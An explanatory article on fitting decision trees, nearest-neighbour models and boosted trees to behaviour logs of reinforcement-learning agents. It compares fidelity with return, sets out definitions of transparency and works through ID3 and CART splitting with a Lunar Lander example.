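# Decision trees, nearest neighbours and boosted trees as baselines for explaining reinforcement-learning agents

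## What does it mean to explain an agent by fitting a simple model to its behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score instead of examples of correct behaviour. The programs that do best at hard tasks usually store what they learn in a neural network, which people cannot read the way they read a set of rules. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make these programs understandable. In one standard method, a researcher records what the program does in many situations, fits a simple model to the record, and reads that model instead of the network.

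*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that build a readable stand-in for an opaque program. Half of them use a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. Researchers who propose something more elaborate need something to compare it with. *BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares its tree-shaped model with ID3 and CART decision trees, k-nearest neighbours and gradient-boosted trees, among others. All four are general-purpose methods that predate deep reinforcement learning.

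### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. For example, in *Lunar Lander*, a small physics simulation in Farama's Gymnasium library of test tasks, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The state is a list of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent has four possible actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine.

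The reward at each step goes up as the lander gets closer to the pad and slows down, and goes down as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. A frame of main-engine fire costs 0.3 points and a frame of side-engine fire 0.03. A safe landing brings another 100 points and a crash takes 100 away. One attempt, from the top of the screen until the lander crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest, is an episode, and the return is the total reward that the agent collects in it:

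$$G = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Farama counts an episode as solved at 200 points. (Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, in which a reward $i$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^i$ as much, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Scores for finished agents are normally plain sums.)

A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, $a = \pi(s)$. Many agents arrive at their policy by way of an action-value function, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define as

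$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the lander is dropping fast just above the pad, and the values are 150 for firing the main engine and about 40 for each of the other three actions. An agent that picks the action with the largest value fires the main engine. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one such estimate per action. The Lunar Lander agent that Liu and colleagues set out to explain was a DQN with an average return of 283.33, well above the solving threshold.

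Anyone with the file for such an agent can compute its action for any state, but the policy is stored in a form that is hard to understand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an agent of modest size for a balancing task, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. With eight inputs and four outputs, as Lunar Lander would require, that network would have 69,124 adjustable numbers. No single number represents "falling too fast", and each unit in the second layer mixes the outputs of all 256 units in the first. Qing and colleagues consider it intractable to explain the whole network by following its parameters one by one. Secrecy is sometimes a second obstacle. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one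 that its owner keeps secret.

### From a record of behaviour to a readable model

Behaviour is easier to get at. Call the trained agent the teacher and the simple model the surrogate. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, run the teacher for 1,000 episodes per task and write down every state it visits together with the action it takes there. The result is a behaviour log,

$$D = \{(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots\}, \qquad a_i = \pi(s_i)$$

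The problem is now ordinary classification. Each action, such as "fire the main engine", is a class label, and the eight numbers describing the state are the inputs. A standard algorithm fits a classifier to predict the action from the state, and a person then reads the classifier. On Lunar Lander, a tree might contain a branch like "if vertical velocity is below some threshold and neither leg touches the ground, fire the main engine".

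The logs can be large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted CART trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes of simulated drones and kept another 20,000 pairs for checking. Fitting the surrogate once, to states the teacher visited, is called behaviour cloning. More elaborate schemes run the surrogate, record the action the teacher would have taken in each state the surrogate reached, and fit the surrogate again.

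Liu and colleagues choose to use only states and actions, without access to the teacher's network or its Q-values, and they cut each episode into separate pairs before fitting anything. The classifier has no information about the order of events, about reward, or about how much better the chosen action was than the alternatives. A state where the main engine is worth 150 and the alternatives 40 gets the same label as a state where the main engine is worth 101 and doing nothing is worth 100, and a basic classifier gives both states equal weight in training.

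The researcher's choice of inputs also affects how closely a simple model matches the agent and how easy the model is to understand. The drones' raw observations were 14 numbers, and trees fitted to those matched the network only 78.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.9% after Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target, so the better trees describe the agent's behaviour in terms the researchers chose. In Atari games, the state is a stack of screen images, so Qian and colleagues use a neural encoder to compress the images into 16 numbers and fit the surrogate to those. A reader has to find out what each number represents before such a tree explains much. This problem doesn't arise in Lunar Lander, where the eight numbers already have plain meanings.

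### Two ways to score a surrogate

Fidelity is the share of states in which surrogate and teacher choose the same action. Write $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate and $D$ for the set of test states:

$$\text{fidelity}_D(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)]$$

The bracket counts 1 where the two actions match and 0 where they differ, so a surrogate that matches the teacher in 940 of 1,000 states has a fidelity of 0.94. To measure return, a researcher takes the teacher away, lets the surrogate choose every action in $N$ fresh episodes, and averages what it earns:

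$$\bar{G}(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{T_k-1} r_{k,t}$$

The first number measures how closely the simple model's choices match the agent's, and the second measures how well the model does at the task. Only the first formula includes the teacher, which is the agent being explained.

This separation is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* fitted trees to neural networks that classified data such as heart patients and DNA sequences. It defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and network agree, and reported accuracy separately. On one set of DNA sequences, the tree was right 87.6% of the time but agreed with its network only 85.7% of the time, so it must have been right on some examples that the network got wrong. An agent's task has no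 correct answers to check each action against. Bewley points out in *Am I Building a White Box Agent* that nobody can mark a single engine burn as correct in itself, so return has to stand in for accuracy.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) report a tree that earned a higher return than the teacher it was fitted to. Their Lunar Lander teacher averaged 149 points, short of the 200 that count as a solution, while the tree averaged 233. They suspect that the teacher had overfitted, or adapted too closely to its training experience, and that the simpler tree generalised better. Whatever the cause, a tree that copied the teacher in every state would have earned the teacher's return, so this one must choose different actions in some states that affect the return. A fitted tree can also earn less than its teacher. On HalfCheetah, a simulated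 running robot, the same procedure produced a tree with a return of 5,023 from a teacher with 8,898.

Equal returns would not settle the matter either, since two quite different styles of landing can earn the same points.

A fidelity score also depends on which states are counted. Bewley distinguishes fidelity on the states the teacher visits, on the states the surrogate reaches when it acts, and on states chosen for their interest, such as those where a mistake has serious consequences. The three generally differ, and the gap between the first two (distribution shift) is a main reason why a close imitator can still fail. Even on the teacher's own states, a high score may mean little. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, one agent trained on the game MsPacman took a single action throughout its recorded episodes, so a surrogate that always chose that action would match the log perfectly without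 using the screen at all.

### Explaining an agent or replacing it

The right score depends on the surrogate's purpose, and the literature is often vague about this. Bewley borrows a distinction between two purposes from older work on rule extraction. A researcher may want a readable policy that does the job and can replace the neural network. Return is then the right measure, and fidelity doesn't matter for its own sake. Or the network will stay in service and the researcher wants to understand it. Fidelity then matters, and a surrogate that outperforms its teacher is a problem because it hides the teacher's faults. The 233-point lunar lander surrogate is therefore an excellent replacement for its teacher but a doubtful explanation of it.

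Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, mostly treat the tree as a replacement for the neural network it is extracted from. They use trees because trees are far easier to verify mathematically. For a toy version of Pong, they prove that a tree policy never loses, after making the paddle slightly longer to fix a losing case that verification had found. Bewley objects that they treat such results as findings about the network, but their text mostly claims properties of the tree. That seems right, because the proof protects a user only if the tree is what runs. Farooq and Iqbal do want conclusions about the network, which require an extra check. After verifying safety properties of the drone trees, they simulated the original networks, and the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

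Many projects mix the two aims. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* presents its tree as an explanation and monitors fidelity, but its primary measure is whether the tree can maintain balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticise this practice in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that existing methods favour samples that lead to high reward, so the extracted policy drifts away from the agent it is supposed to describe. To correct this, they subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate and teacher assign different probabilities to an action.

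A surrogate also differs from a policy that was readable from the start. In what Saulières calls the inherently understandable approach, the agent learns a tree, an equation or a set of rules directly and uses it to make decisions. A surrogate is a separate model, so some question always remains about whether it resembles the policy that makes the decisions.

### Matching the choices without matching the computation

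Even if the surrogate has high fidelity on well-chosen test states, other rules may fit the teacher's behaviour equally well. On a typical descent the lander slows as it nears the ground, so height and speed are correlated in the log. A network might fire the main engine in response to speed while a tree tests height, and the two could still choose the same action in every logged state. A reader of the tree would then wrongly conclude that the agent responds to height. Only an unusual state, such as a lander high up and motionless, would reveal the difference.

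Rudin illustrates this argument with an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions quite accurately with a rule about race, and a defendant who read the rule would be misinformed about the model. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, and concluded that the score depended on race.

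Rudin also makes the simpler objection that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so one cannot trust it. For an agent, this is partly fixable, because anyone who can see the teacher's action in a given state can compare it with the surrogate's and discard the explanation when they differ. But this check can't detect when the surrogate chooses the same action as the teacher for a different reason.

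More data helps only up to a point. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts agreement on a finite set of points with full equivalence, in which surrogate and teacher give the same output for every input in the domain of interest. Full equivalence would rule out the altitude mistake, since it covers the unusual states too. But it would not show how the network arrives at its outputs, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps. Liu, Chen and Tan's method treats matching behaviour as a sign of matching systems, which they acknowledge is a hypothesis.

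The best direct measurement of how often models agree on answers but differ on reasons comes from language models, so it applies to agents and trees only by analogy. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions. It measured how well one model's confidence in its answers predicted another's, then deleted sentences from the prompts and measured whether the same deletions affected both models. The median squared correlation across pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. The gap narrowed, and could reverse, on the questions that both models got right, which suggests that some of the agreement on answers came from both models answering correctly.

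A similar test is possible for surrogates. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a measure called internal faithfulness, which applies the same attribution method to the original model and the surrogate and checks how much their lists of most important features overlap. Despite its name, the measure compares which inputs matter to each model, not their internal steps. A behaviour log isn't enough to compute it, because the original model has to be queried on altered states.

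Rudin suggests renaming such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". That label is accurate for a tree fitted to a lunar lander's log. The branch about vertical velocity summarises what the teacher did in the states it visited, but showing that the network itself tests vertical velocity would require evidence from outside the log.

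## Why are old, simple classifiers used as the point of comparison?

A researcher who proposes a new way to summarise an agent's behaviour has to show that it improves on the summaries anyone can already make. A few lines of standard code will fit a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model or a set of boosted trees to a behaviour log. The decision-tree algorithms CART and ID3 date from 1984 and 1986, and researchers know their strengths and weaknesses well. If a simple classifier copies an agent as closely as the new method does, the new method needs some other advantage.

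ID3 and CART choose each test by how cleanly it sorts the logged actions. Liu and colleagues argue that this gives the branches no meaning of their own, so a tree gets much harder to understand as it gets deeper. In BET, each branch stands for an action, and a state goes down the branch whose representative states it most resembles. They argue that BET stays readable at depth and also copies the agent better, but their numerical comparisons cover return, win rate and fidelity and do not measure readability.

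Comparing BET with the classic models is also fair because they all need only states and actions. VIPER, the tree-extraction method of Bastani and colleagues, also uses the teacher's Q-values to help choose its training states, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe in a survey of explainable reinforcement learning. If a method like that performs best, the extra information may be the reason.

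Comparing several baselines can also indicate how hard an agent is to summarise. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report a rule of thumb that if many different algorithms perform about equally well on a data set, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist. So if trees, neighbours and boosting all reach similar fidelity on a log, it is probably worth searching for a small tree. The rule concerns prediction on a fixed data set, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about return.

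### Three meanings of "transparent"

Liu and colleagues call all four classic models "fully transparent". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that such a claim means little until its author defines transparency, and offers three definitions. Lipton excludes reinforcement learning, but the definitions still apply to a surrogate fitted to a log of an agent's behaviour, because the surrogate is an ordinary classifier.

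A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time, using the model's parameters. Lipton notes that a tree's simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the length of one calculation. A tree of depth $d$ with two branches at each test contains up to $2^d - 1$ tests, but a single prediction uses at most $d$ of them. At depth 10, that is up to 1,023 tests in the tree and at most ten per prediction. Someone could easily trace why such a tree fires the main engine in one state without understanding the policy as a whole.

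A nearest-neighbour model does much worse on this count. It stores the log, finds the $k$ recorded states closest to the new one and takes a vote among their actions. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues), a test suite for explanation methods, includes a Lunar Lander log of 219,392 state-action pairs. A person searching it exhaustively would have to compute 219,392 distances, each with eight squared differences, or about 1.76 million multiplications. A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units needs 68,608 multiplications for the same task. By this measure, the nearest-neighbour model takes about 26 times as much work as a network it might be used to explain. Lipton argues more generally that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks.

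Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees. With 100 rounds and one tree per action in each round, a Lunar Lander surrogate would have 400 trees. At depth 6, one decision could take 2,400 comparisons, plus the additions.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, a test on vertical velocity meets this standard, but a test on one of the 16 numbers that Qian and colleagues' encoder extracts from an Atari screen doesn't, however small the tree. In a nearest-neighbour model, each stored state is a real moment from the log, but the distance adds up differences in position, speed and tilt, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. In a boosted model, a person can read any single test, but each tree corrects the sum of the trees before it, so one tree's outputs make little sense alone.

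Lipton treats algorithmic transparency as a property of the learning algorithm. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead applies the term to the procedure that turns an input into an output, and counts nearest neighbours as transparent because that procedure is easy to state. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also requires that the path from input to output be open to inspection. This looser definition excludes very little. Even a neural network with published weights arguably meets it, because anyone can inspect every multiplication.

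Applied to the three kinds of model, Lipton's definitions give roughly these answers:

| Model | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (ID3, CART) | Good if small; in a deep tree, only single decisions are easy to trace | Good if the inputs have plain meanings | Fair: each split follows a stated rule, but the finished tree may not be the best one |
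| Nearest neighbours | Poor with a large log | Depends on the inputs and the distance measure | Good: training only stores the log |
| Boosted trees | Poor at usual sizes | Weak: readable tests, but trees that depend on one another | Fair: each round follows a stated rule, but the combined result is hard to foresee |

### How the taxonomies sort them

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) review about 400 publications. Their widely used classification separates transparent models, which people can understand directly, from models that need a second method to explain them. Decision trees and nearest neighbours are transparent. Ensembles of trees are in the second group, along with neural networks, and meet none of the review's three levels of transparency.

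How transparent a model is depends on its details. A small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent. For nearest neighbours, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say transparency depends on the features, the distance function and the number of neighbours that vote. They don't list the size of the stored log, which for Lunar Lander accounts for most of the work of making a prediction.

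They also treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is decomposable as well, but Lipton's definitions don't imply this. For example, a person can easily calculate the result of a three-level tree over encoder outputs by hand, but the tree's tests mean nothing to them.

By this classification, boosted trees should not be on Liu and colleagues' list of fully transparent models. Researchers differ in how they treat these models in practice. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) calls boosted regression trees human-interpretable, while Xiong and colleagues fit boosted trees to agents' logs and then use a separate method to explain the trees.

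In a recent survey of explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières finds no agreed taxonomy and sorts surrogates by their form. Half of the works use trees. Of the rest, nine use graphs, five use programs, two use rules and two use equations. There is no category for nearest neighbours or boosting. The field's own practice therefore suggests a tree as the baseline, while the other two look more like imports from general machine learning.

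### Trees in reinforcement learning before deep networks

Reinforcement-learning agents used decision trees to learn well before anyone used trees to explain deep networks. *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) introduced an algorithm called G for agents whose observations consist of many yes-or-no values. G starts by treating the whole environment as a single state. As the agent gathers experience, G checks whether the estimated Q-values differ significantly depending on whether some input bit is 0 or 1. If so, it splits the state in two on that bit and repeats the check within each part. The result is a decision tree that ignores inputs with no detectable bearing on reward. In one test domain, G reliably found the optimal policy, while neural networks trained with many different settings never did.

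Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, learned from a fixed record instead. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$. Their method, fitted Q iteration, turns the record into a series of ordinary regression problems. In round $N$, a regression model learns to predict, from $s_i$ and $a_i$, the target

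$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(s'_i, a')$$

so each round looks one step further ahead than the last. A behaviour log would not be enough for this, since it leaves out the rewards. Ernst and colleagues got good results from ensembles of regression trees, and the best accuracy from a type called extremely randomized trees.

Saulières lists this work among the inherently understandable tree policies, but it uses an ensemble, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues exclude ensembles from the transparent models. The more accurate learners were already less readable than a single tree.

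Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, observed that methods which try to represent Q-values accurately grow much larger trees than the policy needs. Their algorithm adds a split only when the estimated increase in the policy's future reward is large enough. In a simulated environment, it matched or beat earlier tree methods while producing smaller trees. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the work included no experiments with human readers, so it did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

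### Rudin's case for readable models, and for better trees

Rudin argues that simple classifiers are serious competitors on structured data with meaningful features, where boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than short lists of rules. Many researchers assume that a more complicated model must be more accurate, which Rudin calls a myth for this kind of data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Performance improved more when researchers read the models, noticed problems in the data and corrected them.

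Electrical failures are partly unpredictable, which limits how well any model can predict them. But if an agent always takes the same action in the same state, its action is fully predictable from the state, and a more complicated model can keep gaining fidelity by copying finer details of the logged behaviour. Simple models may therefore fall behind complicated ones on Lunar Lander, even though the eight numbers that describe its state are meaningful features.

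Rudin argues that readable models should make the decisions themselves rather than serve as surrogates for other models. Rudin distrusts a surrogate that sometimes disagrees with the original model, and one that never disagreed would make the original unnecessary. Rudin and colleagues count trees extracted from agents, including VIPER's, as after-the-fact approximations. In 2021, however, they knew of no general method for producing deep reinforcement learning policies that were readable and also performed well.

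They also give a reason to doubt CART as a representative of readable models. CART and ID3 are greedy: they choose the best-looking test at the top of the tree, move down and never go back to repair a bad choice. Newer algorithms such as GOSDT search for the tree that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot (\text{number of leaves of } f)$$

where $f$ is the tree, $z_i$ is a training example and $C$ sets the price of an extra leaf. On Monk 2, a small classic data set, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves and 69.44% test accuracy. GOSDT found one with nine leaves and 73.15%. A new method that beats CART may therefore have beaten only CART's way of growing trees, and a small tree that does just as well may exist.

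Computing time is one reason to keep using the greedy algorithms. In 2021, the optimal methods could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. Xiong and colleagues' Lunar Lander log has over 200,000 examples, and most of its inputs are continuous. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes greedy heuristics based on CART and ID3 as the common way to learn trees.

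### Model classes and training procedures

Liu and colleagues also compare BET with DAgger, VIPER and BOCMER, three methods that keep an existing kind of model and change how it learns. DAgger trains the surrogate on additional states that it reached while acting, and VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake would be serious. A person reads a tree trained with VIPER in the same way as any other decision tree.

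The distinction matters when a new method changes both things. Write $F(c, p)$ for the score of model class $c$ under training procedure $p$. Suppose a new class $N$ with a new procedure $q$ beats an ordinary tree trained by behaviour cloning, $b$. The gain has two parts:

$$F(N,q) - F(\text{tree},b) = \underbrace{F(N,q) - F(\text{tree},q)}_{\text{change of class}} + \underbrace{F(\text{tree},q) - F(\text{tree},b)}_{\text{change of procedure}}$$

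An experiment that compares only the two original methods measures the left-hand side. Suppose their fidelities are 0.95 and 0.80. If a tree trained with $q$ would score 0.94, nearly all the gain comes from the procedure, and a researcher could have kept the familiar tree. If it would score 0.81, most of the gain comes from the new class. A researcher has to train that tree to find out which is true. The new procedure may also help one class more than another, so a full answer requires $F(N,b)$ as well.

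BET learns from a fixed log, as ID3 and CART do, so comparing it with them mainly tests its structure. VIPER differs from BET in both structure and training data. BET earned a higher return than VIPER on every task, but readers can't tell from that result whether BET would do even better with VIPER's choice of states. They also can't tell whether VIPER's data would help a nearest-neighbour model as much as a tree, because Liu and colleagues report only one score per task for each training procedure.

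## How do ID3 and CART turn an agent's record into a tree, and what can be read from it?

ID3 and CART both start with the whole behaviour log as one group, split it using the best question they can find about the state, and do the same within each resulting group. They differ in the questions they allow, the formulas they use to score them, and how they stop.

### ID3: one branch for every value

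According to Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), ID3 grew out of a chess problem posed by the AI researcher Donald Michie. The task was to decide, from simple features of an endgame position, whether the side with a knight was lost against the side with a rook.

The algorithm scores questions by entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share $p_a$ of the states in group $C$ have the action $a$, then

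$$H(C) = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

A group with a single action has entropy 0, and an even mix of two actions has entropy 1. When a feature $f$ divides $C$ into subgroups $C_1, \dots, C_v$, its information gain is the average drop in entropy:

$$\text{gain}(f) = H(C) - \sum_{i=1}^{v} \frac{|C_i|}{|C|} H(C_i)$$

ID3 then works as follows:

1. If all states in the group have the same action, it makes a leaf with that action.
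2. Otherwise it computes the gain of every feature that it has not already tested higher up on the same path.
3. It splits on the feature with the largest gain, with one branch for each value of that feature.
4. It repeats these steps in every branch.

Take a log of ten lander states, six with the action "fire" and four with "do nothing". Its entropy is $-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 = 0.971$. Suppose the lander is falling fast in five of the states and fires in all of them. In the five slow states it fires once and does nothing four times. The fast group has entropy 0 and the slow group 0.722, so

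$$\text{gain}(\text{speed}) = 0.971 - (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.722) = 0.610$$

Horizontal position separates the same states less cleanly, with four "fire" and one "do nothing" on one side and two "fire" and three "do nothing" on the other. Its gain is 0.125, lower than the gain for speed, so ID3 tests speed first. The fast branch becomes a leaf. In the slow branch, ID3 looks for another feature that separates the one "fire" state from the four "do nothing" states.

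Memory was scarce in 1986, and ID3 began by building a tree from a random subset of the data. It tested the tree on the remaining examples, added some of the misclassified ones to the subset and repeated the process with the larger subset. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 features.

ID3 requires every feature to have a small set of separate values, but six of the eight numbers in a Lunar Lander state are continuous. Someone has to divide those six into ranges before building the tree, and the tree can only be as precise as the ranges. With ten ranges for each continuous feature, the eight features allow four million combinations, so a full tree would soon run out of logged states to split.

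Information gain also favours features with many values. Quinlan shows that dividing one value into two can never lower a feature's gain. If altitude were cut so finely that each of the ten lander states had its own range, its gain would be 0.971, the maximum, even if altitude had no bearing on the action. A group working on medical data found this problem when the algorithm chose the patient's age, in nine ranges, over features that specialists thought more relevant. Their program, ASSISTANT, avoided it by allowing only two branches per test.

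Third, when no logged state has a particular value, ID3 makes a "null" leaf for that value, with no answer. A surrogate that has to fly the lander may well reach that leaf and would then have no action to take. Quinlan suggests giving the leaf the most common answer in the group above it.

### CART: two branches and a threshold

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone set out CART in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. CART always makes two branches, and it handles continuous features directly. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, describe how it works on an agent's log. For each feature $f$ and each possible threshold $\tau$, the algorithm puts the states with $s^{(f)} < \tau$ on one side and the rest on the other. It keeps the pair $(f, \tau)$ that most reduces the Gini impurity,

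$$G(C) = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

which is the probability that two states drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different actions. The reduction is

$$\Delta G = G(C) - \frac{|C_0|}{|C|}G(C_0) - \frac{|C_1|}{|C|}G(C_1)$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the two sides. The ten lander states have an impurity of $1 - 0.36 - 0.16 = 0.48$. After the split on speed, the fast group has impurity 0 and the slow group 0.32, an average of 0.16, so the reduction is 0.32. For position it is only 0.08. CART therefore makes the same choice as ID3.

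The search tries every candidate split at each step, up to 1.3 million for the first split in Xiong and colleagues' Lunar Lander log, but it is still greedy.

Unlike ID3, CART can split on the same feature again further down a path, using a new threshold, so it can isolate a narrow range of vertical speed when that helps separate the logged actions. Each leaf predicts the most common action among its states. If the actions are continuous, such as an engine throttle, CART instead chooses splits that reduce the variance of the actions, and each leaf predicts their mean.

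Thresholds don't completely remove the bias towards features with many values. A continuous feature has many places to cut, and one of them may look good by chance. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, also uses thresholds. In *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, Quinlan penalized these tests and got smaller trees that predicted better.

### How much does the scoring formula matter?

Speed is an easy choice for the split. The table adds three more features of the same ten states, each already cut into two ranges. An error is a state whose action differs from the most common action in its branch, and there are four errors before any split.

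| Feature | "Fire" / "do nothing" in each branch | Information gain | Gini reduction | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | 5/0 and 1/4 | 0.610 | 0.320 | 3 |
| Rate of rotation | 5/1 and 1/3 | 0.256 | 0.163 | 2 |
| Tilt | 3/0 and 3/4 | 0.281 | 0.137 | 1 |
| Height | 2/0 and 4/4 | 0.171 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Horizontal position | 4/1 and 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 1 |

If speed were missing from the log, the tree would split on tilt under entropy, giving one small group with a single action, but on rotation under Gini, giving two groups that each contain mostly one action. In *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, Breiman (1996) worked out the ideal split under each criterion and found that the two differ.

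Counting errors would be simpler than either formula, but it can miss a useful split. The split in the height row isolates two states where the lander always fires, yet the number of errors stays at four. *A Hybrid Tsallis-Polarization Impurity Measure for Decision Trees* (2026) explains that the error rate doesn't reflect a change that leaves the majority as it was. According to the same paper, Gini is the usual default because it needs no logarithms and so takes little computation.

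Gini and entropy are close relatives. *Learning accurate and interpretable tree-based models* (2024) places both in a larger family, whose simplest members have the form

$$I_\alpha(C) = \frac{1 - \sum_a p_a^{\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is Gini impurity, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes entropy, measured with natural logarithms.

It is less clear how often the two criteria disagree on real data. A thread in a software user forum, *Gain Ratio vs. Gini*, cites a figure of 2% from a linked paper, but this is weak evidence, and the rate must depend on the data. *Theoretical Comparison between the Gini Index and Information Gain Criteria* (Raileanu and Stoffel, 2004) reports that many earlier experiments had failed to settle which criterion gives better trees. *CART-ELC* (2025) tries both on trees with diagonal splits and reports accuracies within two percentage points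 of each other on six data sets. The choice of criterion probably matters much less than the depth of the tree or the choice of input features.

A comparison that lists ID3 and CART as separate baselines may in effect have run CART twice with slightly different scoring. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, "gini" and "entropy" are two values of one setting, which the documentation, quoted in the blog post *Decision Trees*, describes as the function that measures the quality of a split. Switching to "entropy" changes only that function, so the learner still makes two-way splits at numeric thresholds, as CART does. If a researcher calls the result ID3, close scores for the two baselines would be no surprise. Weka, another machine-learning toolkit, has a separate ID3 implementation that cites Quinlan's 1986 paper as its source. Readers can't tell from the label alone which kind of ID3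 a study used, though a Lunar Lander study that never mentions cutting the features into ranges probably didn't use the original.

### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, both algorithms keep splitting until each leaf contains either a single action or states that no feature can separate. If the log records different actions for two identical states, no tree can separate those actions. This can happen when the teacher chooses at random between good actions or responds to something the logged features leave out.

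Quinlan was worried about noise, meaning errors in the data. In an example with 14 records, changing one label made the smallest correct tree grow from 8 nodes to 12. To keep ID3 from fitting such accidents, Quinlan added a chi-square test, which compares the counts in each branch with those one would expect if the feature were irrelevant:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \left[ \frac{(p_i - p'_i)^2}{p'_i} + \frac{(n_i - n'_i)^2}{n'_i} \right]$$

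Here $p_i$ and $n_i$ are the numbers of "fire" and "do nothing" states in branch $i$, and $p'_i$ and $n'_i$ are the expected numbers. For the split on speed, the expected counts are three and two in each branch and the statistic is 6.67, just above the 6.63 needed for 99% confidence. Position scores 1.67 and fails. (Ten states are really too few, since the test becomes unreliable when expected counts are very small.)

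On a long behaviour log, this test does little to keep a tree small. The statistic grows in proportion to the number of states, so with 1,000 states in the same proportions, position would score 167 and pass easily. The test also assumes independent examples, but consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical. A deterministic teacher doesn't produce random label errors anyway. The reason to limit the tree is to make it readable, and a researcher can do that by capping its depth or number of leaves.

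Stopping as soon as no test helps can also produce a poor tree. Suppose an agent fires a side engine when exactly one of the lander's legs touches the ground, and the four combinations of leg contact are equally common. Testing either leg alone has a gain of zero because it leaves an even mix of actions on both sides, but testing one leg and then the other would separate the actions perfectly. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, built a small task on this pattern, with 200 states scattered over a plane. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, depth-three trees from VIPER, which grows trees with CART, scored 0.34. Their method, which searches for the best tree of a given size, scored 1.00, but it needs a complete mathematical description of the task.

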